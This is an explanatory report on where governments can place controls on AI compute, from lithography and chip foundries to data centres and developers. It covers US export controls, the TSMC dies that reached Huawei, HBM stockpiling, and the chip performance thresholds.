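# Where to place controls on AI compute: chipmakers, data centres or users

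## What are the layers of AI compute, and what does it mean to place a control at one?

"Compute" is short for computing power, and compute governance is the use of rules about computing hardware to influence how people develop and use artificial intelligence. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and the European Union places extra obligations on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. Such rules can bind the few firms that make chips and chipmaking equipment, or the many firms that operate chips, rent them out and train models on them.

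A chip passes through several stages on its way to an AI developer, and each stage is a layer at which a government could intervene. The upstream layers, which come before anyone uses the chip, are chipmaking equipment, chip design, fabrication, memory and packaging, and the first sale. The downstream layers, where somebody runs or uses the chip, are data centres, the compute providers that rent out chips from them, AI developers and end users. Placing a control at a layer means requiring the firms or devices at that layer to carry it out. Much of the argument over placement is about context, which means knowledge of who is using a chip, for what workload and for what purpose, because the firms that are hardest to bypass tend to have the least of it.

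### Counting computation

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. This is an amount of work; a chip's speed is given in FLOP per second. The two are often confused because their abbreviations are nearly identical.

AI chips do two main kinds of work. In training, they run a model over a large amount of data and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. In inference, they run the finished model to answer a question or write some code. A single training run takes far more computation than a single answer, but people ask for many answers. Inference accounts for most AI compute, according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper whose framework much later work uses.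 The estimates they cite include one from Amazon of 90 per cent for its own cloud. The balance looks different at the laboratories that build the largest models. OpenAI split its 2025 capacity about evenly between inference and research (training included), according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The same chip can do either job, so nobody can tell from the chip alone which one it will do.

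The size of a training run is simple arithmetic:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

An Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. A cluster of 30,000 running at 40 per cent of that speed does 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second and reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in about 96 days. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, made developers report runs of that size to the government. With 1,000 chips, the same run would take nearly eight years. A developer who wants to finish a very large run in a useful time therefore needs a very large number of chips, and that number has kept rising. Sastry and colleagues cite a 350-million-fold increase over thirteen years in the compute used for notable models. Chips got cheaper much more slowly, so developers seem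 to have sustained this growth mainly by spending more and building bigger clusters.

### One chip, from lithography to training run

The circuits of an Nvidia B200, a more recent data-centre chip, start as patterns that a lithography machine prints on a silicon wafer with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes these machines. Some analysts whom Sastry and colleagues cite think other equipment could also produce high-end chips, though significantly less efficiently. ASML knows which factory each machine went to, but this is weak evidence about AI, because a factory can use the same machine to print B200s one month and phone processors the next.

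Nvidia designed the chip. It has roughly 90 per cent of the market for such chips, called AI accelerators, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Nvidia’s Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In* (2026). But according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of all AI computing power sold since 2022, and three quarters of that runs on TPUs, which it designs for itself. Google's TPUs alone would then make up nearly a fifth of the total, so Nvidia cannot have 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The 90 per cent figure presumably leaves out chips that a company makes for its own use.

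When Nvidia sells a B200, it knows that the chip is for AI work in a data centre and who the first buyer is. Its top four or five customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to company disclosures that Epoch AI collected. The other half came from a longer list of buyers, and Nvidia cannot tell from a sale alone what any of them will run on the chips.

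TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, fabricates the B200. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced fabrication worldwide at about 90 per cent, which is the relevant measure for AI. Across all contract chipmaking, including older processes, TSMC took 72.5 per cent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9 per cent for Samsung and 5.4 per cent for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Competition in the most advanced processes has increased slightly. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that Intel and Samsung both had chips from the newest, 2-nanometre generation on the market early in 2026, ahead of TSMC, but those chips were for PCs and phones, not AI accelerators.

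TSMC can tell a B200 from a phone chip because it has the design. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, so a rule that counted advanced wafers would mostly count those made for phones and laptops.

The next layer, memory and packaging, is much more specific to AI chips. A B200 needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor, and advanced packaging to join the two. TSMC calls its version of that packaging CoWoS. In 2025, the same four designers took over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90 per cent of its HBM by value, so an order for either is, almost by itself, evidence that somebody is making AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC makes the die roughly 16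 weeks before the chip ships and packages it roughly 8 weeks before, so a regulator who counted chips at packaging would get about two months' notice of the supply to come.

Three companies make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 per cent of the market, Samsung 33 and Micron 18 (the shares are rounded), according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 per cent and Samsung 15, so the ranking can shift quickly even when the suppliers stay the same. In packaging, the number of suppliers is growing. Nvidia has booked more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 and 2027, and other packaging firms, including ASE, Amkor and UMC, are adding lines, according to DIGITIMES's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*. CoWoS has been scarce since 2023, and I-Connect007's *AI Competition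 Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* describes customers taking their orders elsewhere as a result. Intel is preparing a competing method for high-volume production to serve customers in 2027, according to TrendForce.

The packaged chip then goes to a server maker, which mounts it on a board, often with seven others, and adds processors, networking and cooling. The server may go straight to a data centre or pass through a distributor first. Sastry and colleagues group all of this into one step, distribution, in their outline of the supply chain, but it deserves a closer look because the chipmaker can lose track of the chip here. The server maker has a buyer's name and a delivery address, and a distributor knows the next buyer. If that buyer sells the server on, companies further up the chain may never learn of it. This can happen while the chip is still upstream, in the sense that no one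 is running it yet.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. When one of these companies rents chips to others, it is a compute provider and has a continuing relationship with the user that no chipmaker has. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out that providers already keep billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. They think this is probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to measure how much compute a job consumed. These records would not reveal, for example, what data went into the training. They also call compute providers a more precise instrument than chip export controls, because renting out compute allows more flexibility and specificity than controlling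 physical hardware. When an owner runs its own chips, an arrangement known as on-premises compute, no outside provider has records of how they are used.

The last layer is the developer, who trains a model on the B200 and knows what it is for. Epoch AI measures developers' compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic. Its central estimates for December 2025 are about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Some of these estimates have wide ranges; Google DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. SpaceX has begun renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so one company can be both a developer and a compute provider. Epoch AI pointed out in May 2026 that a lot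 of AI compute lies outside these laboratories.

The number of important firms does not grow steadily down the chain. Five owners hold 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, which is concentrated by most standards. The difference from the layers upstream is that the other 29 per cent is spread among scattered owners, and a new one needs only money and a supplier, whereas a new ASML would need decades. Some companies also span several layers. Google designs TPUs, pays supply partners such as Broadcom for them, owns the data centres that hold them and trains models on them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* dates TPU sales to outsiders such as Anthropic to 2026. Until then Google was the only direct customer for TPUs, so a rule on sales to outside users would not have applied to them.

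### Why hardware, when AI also needs data and algorithms

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. It is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, which requires a large building, a grid connection and permits. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, in the last resort by switching it off. Access to a published algorithm can't be cut off this way, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s. Compute is also quantifiable, since officials can count chips, look up their speed and use the arithmetic above to work out the largest run that a cluster could finish in a given time. Finally, it comes from a concentrated supply chain.

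These properties belong to different layers. Concentration is strongest in manufacturing. Detectability applies mostly to big data centres, since a crate of chips in a warehouse draws no power. Even with a data centre, outsiders can detect little more than its size. Sastry and colleagues concede that most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware, that imagery may not show which ones run AI, and that an owner could hide a site underground or inside another industrial facility. The power to exclude users passes to whoever holds the chip. Nvidia can refuse to sell to a buyer, but it loses that power once the buyer has the chip, unless something in the chip preserves it.

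*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists only detectability, excludability and quantifiability as properties of compute. It describes concentration as temporary, with the window for building controls into hardware already narrowing. The market figures support this for packaging, but less so for fabrication. TSMC's revenue grew by 12.1 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, slightly faster than the 11.5 per cent for the ten largest foundries together, though a single quarter is weak evidence.

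All of this applies to large amounts of compute. A single copy of a trained model can run on relatively few chips, and Sastry and colleagues accept that controlling compute is a poor way to govern small deployments, particularly of models whose weights anyone can download.

### Duty, mechanism and breach

When people say that a control sits "at" a layer, they can mean where the legal duty falls, where the mechanism operates, or where a breach becomes visible, and these are often three different layers.

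Suppose a law required Nvidia to build a location check into every chip, to test whether the chip is where its owner or exporter says it is. The duty falls on a chipmaker, upstream, so nobody can buy a new Nvidia chip without the feature. But the check runs later, in a data centre, on a chip that someone else owns, and that owner controls the room, the power and the network cable. If the chip has gone to the wrong country, whoever sends the location queries, which might be Nvidia, the exporter or a government office, gets a late reply or none. Calling this an upstream control correctly describes who has the duty, but it is misleading about where the check runs and who receives the evidence.

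Other controls come apart in other ways:

| Control | Who bears the duty | Where the mechanism operates | Where a breach becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence for AI chips | Chipmaker or exporter | At the sale or the border | In a data centre abroad, if anyone looks |
| Location check in the chip | Chipmaker | On the chip, in its owner's data centre | With whoever receives the chip's replies |
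| Know-your-customer (KYC) duty to establish who a customer is and who owns it | Compute provider | When the customer opens an account | In company ownership records, or in what the customer later does |
| Duty to report large training runs | AI developer | In the developer's own count of FLOP | In the compute provider's usage records |

The control in the first row is the one used on a large scale, and it has a wide gap. Ansari observes that export controls assume somebody can check who uses a chip after the sale and can notice diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold chip to a forbidden place or user. The controls themselves provide no way to do either. The control in the last row also has a weakness, because a developer that owns its data centre keeps the records that would expose it.

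Choosing a layer involves a trade-off between covering more chips and knowing more about how they are used. A duty on the few companies in the upstream layers covers nearly every advanced chip, and a buyer who dislikes the rule has almost no other supplier. But those companies know little beyond what the chip is and who first bought it. Compute providers and developers know much more about that use, but a user can avoid a rule on providers by switching to another one, splitting a job into smaller pieces, or buying chips and running them privately.

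How much either weakness matters depends on the purpose of the control. Governments and researchers have three main purposes in mind. Export controls are meant to stop particular countries and organisations from getting or using advanced chips. Licensing would require a developer to get permission before starting a training run above a certain size. Treaty verification would let the parties to an international AI agreement check that the others are complying.

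## Why are controls on chipmakers hard to evade, and how are they evaded anyway?

Controls near the start of the AI chip supply chain need to cover only a few companies: the one maker of EUV machines, a handful of advanced foundries and three makers of HBM. Government inspectors could visit every plant, and a new one would be hard to hide. Ansari cites an assessment by Barnett and colleagues that officials could already monitor the construction of chip factories, and that satellite images and electricity use can show whether an existing factory has shut down.

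If these companies refuse a buyer, it has no equally good supplier to turn to. TSMC was making the Ascend 910, the first in a line of AI chips designed by the Chinese company Huawei. In 2020 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei. That rule extends US controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. TSMC had to stop, and Huawei did not begin selling a second generation until two years later, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

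Controls on chips are also hard to evade because chips, unlike algorithms or trained models, are physical goods. If customs officers stop a crate of them, the buyer goes without until someone makes more.

A country also cannot quickly build its own supply chain. China's largest foundry, SMIC, cannot buy EUV machines, and Epoch AI, in a 2026 analysis of Huawei, expects no advanced Chinese lithography machines until after 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC could fit in more transistors with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines by exposing each layer more times, but its output would fall and its costs would rise.

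### Chipmakers as gatekeepers

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they could have prevented but that others commit and mainly profit from. Kraakman calls it gatekeeper liability when the law holds private parties liable because they can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are standard examples. A rule that makes TSMC turn down a suspicious order works the same way.

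The theory sets four conditions. First, the misconduct must be serious, and penalties on the wrongdoer must be unable to deter it. Second, the gatekeeper must have too little reason of its own to refuse. Third, the gatekeeper must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, whatever other suppliers the wrongdoer could find. Fourth, the law must be able to make the gatekeeper detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

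AI chip exports easily meet the first two conditions. Huawei is in China and already under heavy US sanctions, so the United States has little left to threaten it with, and suppliers have no commercial reason to turn away a paying customer. A later critique, *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), accepts gatekeeper liability only where adding it to penalties on the wrongdoers deters misconduct more efficiently than the alternatives. That is hard to show for corporate fraud, because prosecutors can also go after the company and its managers, but easier for chip exports, because the United States has few ways left to punish Huawei directly.

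The upstream firms differ in how well they meet the third condition. ASML meets it best, because nobody else sells EUV machines. For DUV machines, the difficulty is jurisdiction, because ASML is Dutch. In spring 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wanted the US government to extend the foreign direct product rule to Dutch machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, whether or not the Dutch government acted. TSMC also meets the condition fairly well, because a customer it rejects can go to SMIC but will get a worse chip. Nvidia meets it less well, because a buyer it rejects may find a reseller.

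Detecting evasion is the hard part, especially for foundries. An equipment maker delivers a few very large machines to factories it can identify. A foundry can study its customer's design, but it also has to find out who is behind the customer. TSMC failed to do this, or did it too late, in the best-documented breach of upstream controls so far.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

The House Select Committee on China says in *Moolenaar* (2026) that Huawei used a front company, Sophgo, to obtain millions of Ascend logic dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, placed the orders in its own name. The company denies any link to Huawei.

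The dies went into the Ascend 910B, the successor to the chip TSMC had stopped making in 2020. Analysts at the time thought SMIC made the 910B, and CSET described the series as a product of mainland China. In October 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took a 910B apart and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC informed the US and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo, as Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reported.

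An outside company discovered the breach by opening a finished product, after Huawei already had the dies. TSMC had been in a good position to notice earlier, because the chip that Sophgo ordered closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC itself had made, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. Foundries also had a legal duty to look. In October 2023, BIS had given them new red flags and due-diligence requirements to help them spot restricted designs, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. These facts don't show whether TSMC overlooked the resemblance or preferred not to ask about it.

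Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* reports that government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* cites estimates of about 3 million from both the analysis firm SemiAnalysis and the researcher Lennart Heim. Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million.

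Huawei's next model, the 910C, joins two dies in one package, so the 2 million dies make a smaller number of finished chips. CSIS calculated that they would yield about 750,000 910Cs, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, which implies that Huawei loses about a quarter of the dies in assembly. Epoch AI's model puts Huawei's output at about 300,000 910Bs and just over a million 910Cs between late 2024 and the end of 2026, which requires about 2.4 million working dies. SMIC made some of these, but the TSMC dies could account for most.

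Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more, according to a letter to BIS from Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026). A $1 billion fine is twice the value of the wafers. If TSMC's gain equalled its revenue from them, the fine would deter it only if it expected at least a 50% chance of being caught. Its profit was smaller than its revenue, so a somewhat lower chance would be enough. But detection depended on a teardown that nobody was obliged to carry out.

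### The foundry due-diligence rule

BIS responded in January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Under the 2023 rules, a foundry had to watch for signs that something was wrong. The new rule requires a foundry to presume that any advanced logic chip it makes is a controlled AI chip that needs an export licence, unless it can show otherwise.

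The easiest way for a foundry to overcome the presumption is to make chips for a trusted designer. BIS keeps a list of approved designers, and others can become "authorised" through KYC vetting. For any other designer's chips, the presumption stands unless the foundry, or the company that packages and tests them, can overcome it in another permitted way. Foundries also file quarterly reports with BIS. The rule addresses Kraakman's fourth condition, because a foundry can no longer ship a chip without asking questions and then plead ignorance.

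The presumption is weak on its own, though, because it only determines what kind of chip BIS takes the product to be. Another rule has to require a licence for that kind of chip. BIS had put the worldwide licence requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued at almost the same time. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the two rules as working in tandem. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it.

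Warren argued in July 2026 that this had removed the requirement that made the foundry rule effective, so TSMC could again make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries in third countries. Moolenaar thought it was unclear whether the licence requirement still applied. In a letter that the House Select Committee on China published in August, he wrote that many chip companies seemed to believe it did, and he asked BIS to confirm this.

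The gap was probably narrower than Warren suggested. BIS guidance of May 2026 had confirmed that any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence, wherever it operates. The same order from Sophgo, a Chinese company, would therefore have needed one. The doubt was about designers outside China, including fronts whose Chinese ownership a foundry fails to discover. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

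The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance critique had warned that a new form of gatekeeper liability interacts with existing ones in complex ways. In this case, an administration that wanted to drop one rule cast doubt on another that it may well have wanted to keep.

### Buying before the rule takes effect

Sophgo's orders allegedly broke the law, but Chinese companies got around the controls on memory more simply, by buying early. In December 2024 BIS announced restrictions on HBM, to take effect the next month. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled 13 million stacks of HBM in the last few months of that year, most of them for Huawei. Huawei's 910C chip uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips before losses in assembly.

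A 910C needs both the memory and the TSMC dies, and by the start of 2025 Huawei had large quantities of each. CSIS thought at the time that the memory would last for more than a year of production, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026. If so, the HBM controls will have taken up to two years to take full effect. TechInsights examined the 910C in October 2025 and found that its critical components came from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, according to the House Select Committee on China (2025).

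Components are easier to stockpile than chipmaking plants. HBM stacks, for example, are small and keep well, and sellers welcome the orders. Governments can shorten the time for stockpiling by putting rules into force almost immediately after announcing them, but companies that expect a rule can still buy before the announcement.

Smuggling has added to the supply of memory. Epoch AI estimates the amount from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, but calls this estimate highly speculative.

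### What China can make for itself

Chinese production is a different kind of problem for upstream controls, because a chip that never passes through ASML's newest machines, TSMC or Nvidia gives those companies nothing to refuse. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Their memory comes from several places:

| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Source of memory |
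|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

On paper, these chips add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million in 2026, so Huawei's output for the year is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. An Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The 1.07 million 950s therefore contribute about 540,000 H100-equivalents, and the other 340,000 must come from the 910Cs. So nearly 40 per cent of Huawei's computing power for 2026 comes from a chip that depends on foreign memory and largely on TSMC's dies, neither of which Huawei can count on getting again.

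For now, memory limits Huawei's AI chip production more than logic does. SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave them all of its capacity, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. But CXMT, China's main memory maker, had only just begun producing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in quantity at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis figures, which Epoch AI uses, put CXMT at 5,000 HBM wafer starts a month then and 100,000 a month in 2028. Even with that growth, Huawei could make only about a million H100-equivalents from Chinese HBM in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach about 11 per cent.

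The size of the gap depends on the measure. In memory bandwidth, which matters a great deal when a model generates text, Huawei's domestic output in 2028 would be 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, also make AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same memory. Software adds to China's disadvantage. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI laboratory, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia after failing to complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

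Nvidia's total is also the wrong comparison for some purposes, such as judging whether China can train large models. Huawei's 2026 output is, on paper, 29 times the size of the 30,000-chip H100 cluster that could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months. It is also larger than the entire stock that Epoch AI attributed to SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. China therefore has enough computing power to train large models, although upstream controls have left it with much less than the United States and, according to Epoch AI, have made Huawei's progress harder, slower and more expensive.

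### How long will the concentration last?

Controls on chipmakers work only as long as buyers cannot go elsewhere. Ansari estimates that this might end in about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and about 2036 in an optimistic one. The pessimistic scenario assumes that developers get better at spreading training over many sites and that countries under export controls build their own chip factories. Ansari also expects more efficient algorithms to reduce the number of chips needed for a given level of AI.

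The dates matter to Ansari because building controls into chips would take years. Ansari uses an estimate by Aarne and colleagues of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years for the new chips to become common enough. Work that began in 2026 would finish between about 2032 and 2034, at or after the pessimistic date.

Better algorithms and distributed training would make controlled chips less necessary but wouldn't reduce TSMC's dominance in making them. More foundries could compete with TSMC without weakening the controls much, because American and allied governments can also regulate rivals such as Intel and Samsung. Those governments would lose their leverage if a supplier outside their reach could make good chips in quantity, which at present mostly means a supplier in China.

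The researchers Ansari cites disagree about how close China is to self-sufficiency in chips. Belfield reports that most assessments put it years, if not decades, away, while Cheung describes Chinese chips as approaching parity with recent Western designs. Epoch AI's figures for speed and volume fit Belfield's account much better. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

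But Chinese chipmakers could stay behind and still make a lot of chips. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at most 18 per cent of what Nvidia might make in 2028, but between half and four fifths of what Nvidia is making for the whole world in 2026. If Huawei had chips to spare for export, buyers in other countries could avoid any condition that Washington attached to Nvidia's. 2032 looks like a reasonable date to worry about in that scenario, but too early on Epoch AI's central estimates for 2028.

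The controls themselves may affect the date. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while lenient ones let buyers get around them. Huawei's plans offer some support for the idea that strict controls speed up innovation. Because SMIC cannot print smaller transistors, Huawei intends to stack two or more layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process with 5-nanometre-class dies by 2031. But its AI chips will not use the technique until 2030, and Nvidia should be stacking much denser layers by 2028.

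Most of the machines that bond one layer to another are outside US export controls, though the controls do cover some of the tools Huawei would need to improve its yields and go beyond two layers. Besi, another Dutch company, is the leading maker of one important type of bonding machine. China's share of its sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. If governments restrict bonding machines too, Chinese factories may already have many of the ones they need.

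## What can a control on chip production or sale not know?

A control on chip sales is meant to prevent certain uses, but it applies before anyone has used the chip. Even if nobody smuggled chips, hid behind front companies or stockpiled before a rule took effect, the exporter and the licensing officer would still have to guess the use from proxies they can observe at the time, mainly how fast the chip is, where it is going and who is buying it. A rule based on proxies is over-inclusive if it stops harmless uses and under-inclusive if it misses harmful ones, and most such rules are both.

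Some US export controls refer directly to use. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* distinguishes list-based controls, which cover products by technical description, from end-user controls, which cover named companies, and end-use controls, which cover almost any product intended for a forbidden purpose such as making nuclear weapons. But end-use controls generally apply only when the exporter knows the purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) explains that the Chinese government's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to remove barriers between civilian and military industry, makes it harder for outsiders to tell which products are for weapons. The rule therefore required Americans who help Chinese factories produce chips to get a licence even if they could not determine what the chips were for. It also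 covered sales of advanced AI chips to any buyer in China.

### Destination and buyer

Under the 2022 rule, BIS applied the same presumption of refusal to a Chinese hospital seeking a licence for an advanced chip as to a Chinese missile laboratory. The rule used the destination country as a crude proxy for how the chip would be used. A Chinese company could also easily get around the rule by putting its servers in another country.

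The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule extended the licence requirement to more countries from which BIS feared chips would be diverted, though BIS would normally approve sales there. It also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies based or owned in China, because BIS worried that they would set up data centres abroad and train their models there. A test of ownership was harder to avoid than one based on the delivery address, but it still concerned who received the chips, and a Chinese developer could rent the same chips from a foreign provider with no Chinese parent. Meanwhile, a Chinese-owned firm in Europe that wanted the chips for a harmless purpose faced a presumption of refusal.

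One of the red flags BIS gave foundries in 2023 relied on a proxy they could count, the number of transistors. It applied to an order from a suspect country or owner for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

### The performance thresholds

For the chips themselves, the 2022 rule used a score:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800. Nvidia's A100, its main AI chip before the H100, scored 4,992, just over the threshold, and the H100 scored far above it. Both also met the 600 GB/s threshold.

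The control covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to avoid only one. It kept the speed and slowed the links to make the A800 and the H800, which it sold in China. Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU*. The H20 came after BIS had changed the test.

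| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | Score | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 80 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 80 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 96 | 4.0 |

Link speed was a reasonable thing to measure, because chips that train a large model together constantly exchange partial results and spend more time waiting when the link is slow. But engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less. BIS later concluded that the redesigned chips offered "nearly comparable" training capability, as CSIS reports, and DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s. The H800 was also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, according to Lenovo Press, but this did little to hold back AI developers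 because AI training needs such arithmetic much less than scientific simulations do.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also introduced performance density, roughly the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The purpose was to stop buyers from simply ordering more of a smaller chip, as Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* explains. Cutting a chip in half halves its score but leaves its density the same. Combining the bands that Export Compliance Daily lists with the strictest tier, a data-centre chip now needed a licence if it met any of these conditions:

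- a score of at least 4,800
- a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below all three thresholds. Its score of 2,368 is about 1 per cent below the second. On a die the size of the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, its density is 2.9, below the third. SemiAnalysis described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

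The 2023 thresholds were a decent proxy for a chip's usefulness in training but a poor one for inference. Since BIS no longer counted link speed, Nvidia could restore the full 900 GB/s on the H20. Neither version of the test covered memory, and the H20 has more memory than the H100 and about a fifth more memory bandwidth. To generate text, a chip has to keep reading the model's weights from memory, and with few users at a time this usually limits speed more than arithmetic does. An H20 serving few users can therefore produce text somewhat faster than an H100, though it has only 15 per cent of the H100's speed at arithmetic. A training run limited by arithmetic would need nearly seven H20s to replace one H100.

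A precise threshold reassures honest exporters, but it also gives chip designers an exact limit to design around. A vaguer test would have been harder to design around, but companies had complained that the 2022 rule was already too complex, and one commenter warned that smaller firms would "over-comply" by refusing legitimate sales. Although BIS disagreed that only a few specialists could understand the rule, it simplified the calculation.

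BIS also tried to avoid restricting gaming chips. It exempted chips that score below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres, and asked the public how to exclude more chips that don't matter for large-scale training. BIS therefore judges a chip's use partly by its marketing. But someone can still train a small model on a gaming chip, and Sastry and colleagues warn that some dangerous systems, such as specialised military ones, may need little compute. A threshold high enough to exempt gaming chips will miss such systems.

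### A sales ban in numbers

How much over-inclusion matters depends on how rare harmful users are. Suppose 1,000 buyers in a country each want the same number of advanced chips. Twenty of them would use the chips to do serious harm, but the seller cannot tell which twenty.

In a hypothetical comparison, a complete sales ban would stop 90 per cent of harmful buyers and 95 per cent of harmless ones, who are less willing to deal with smugglers. A control by somebody who can observe how buyers use the chips would stop 60 per cent of harmful buyers and wrongly stop 2 per cent of harmless ones.

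| Control | Harmful buyers stopped | Harmless buyers stopped | Harmless buyers stopped for each harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales ban | 18 of 20 | 931 of 980 | 52 |
| Screening by use | 12 of 20 | 20 of 980 | 1.7 |

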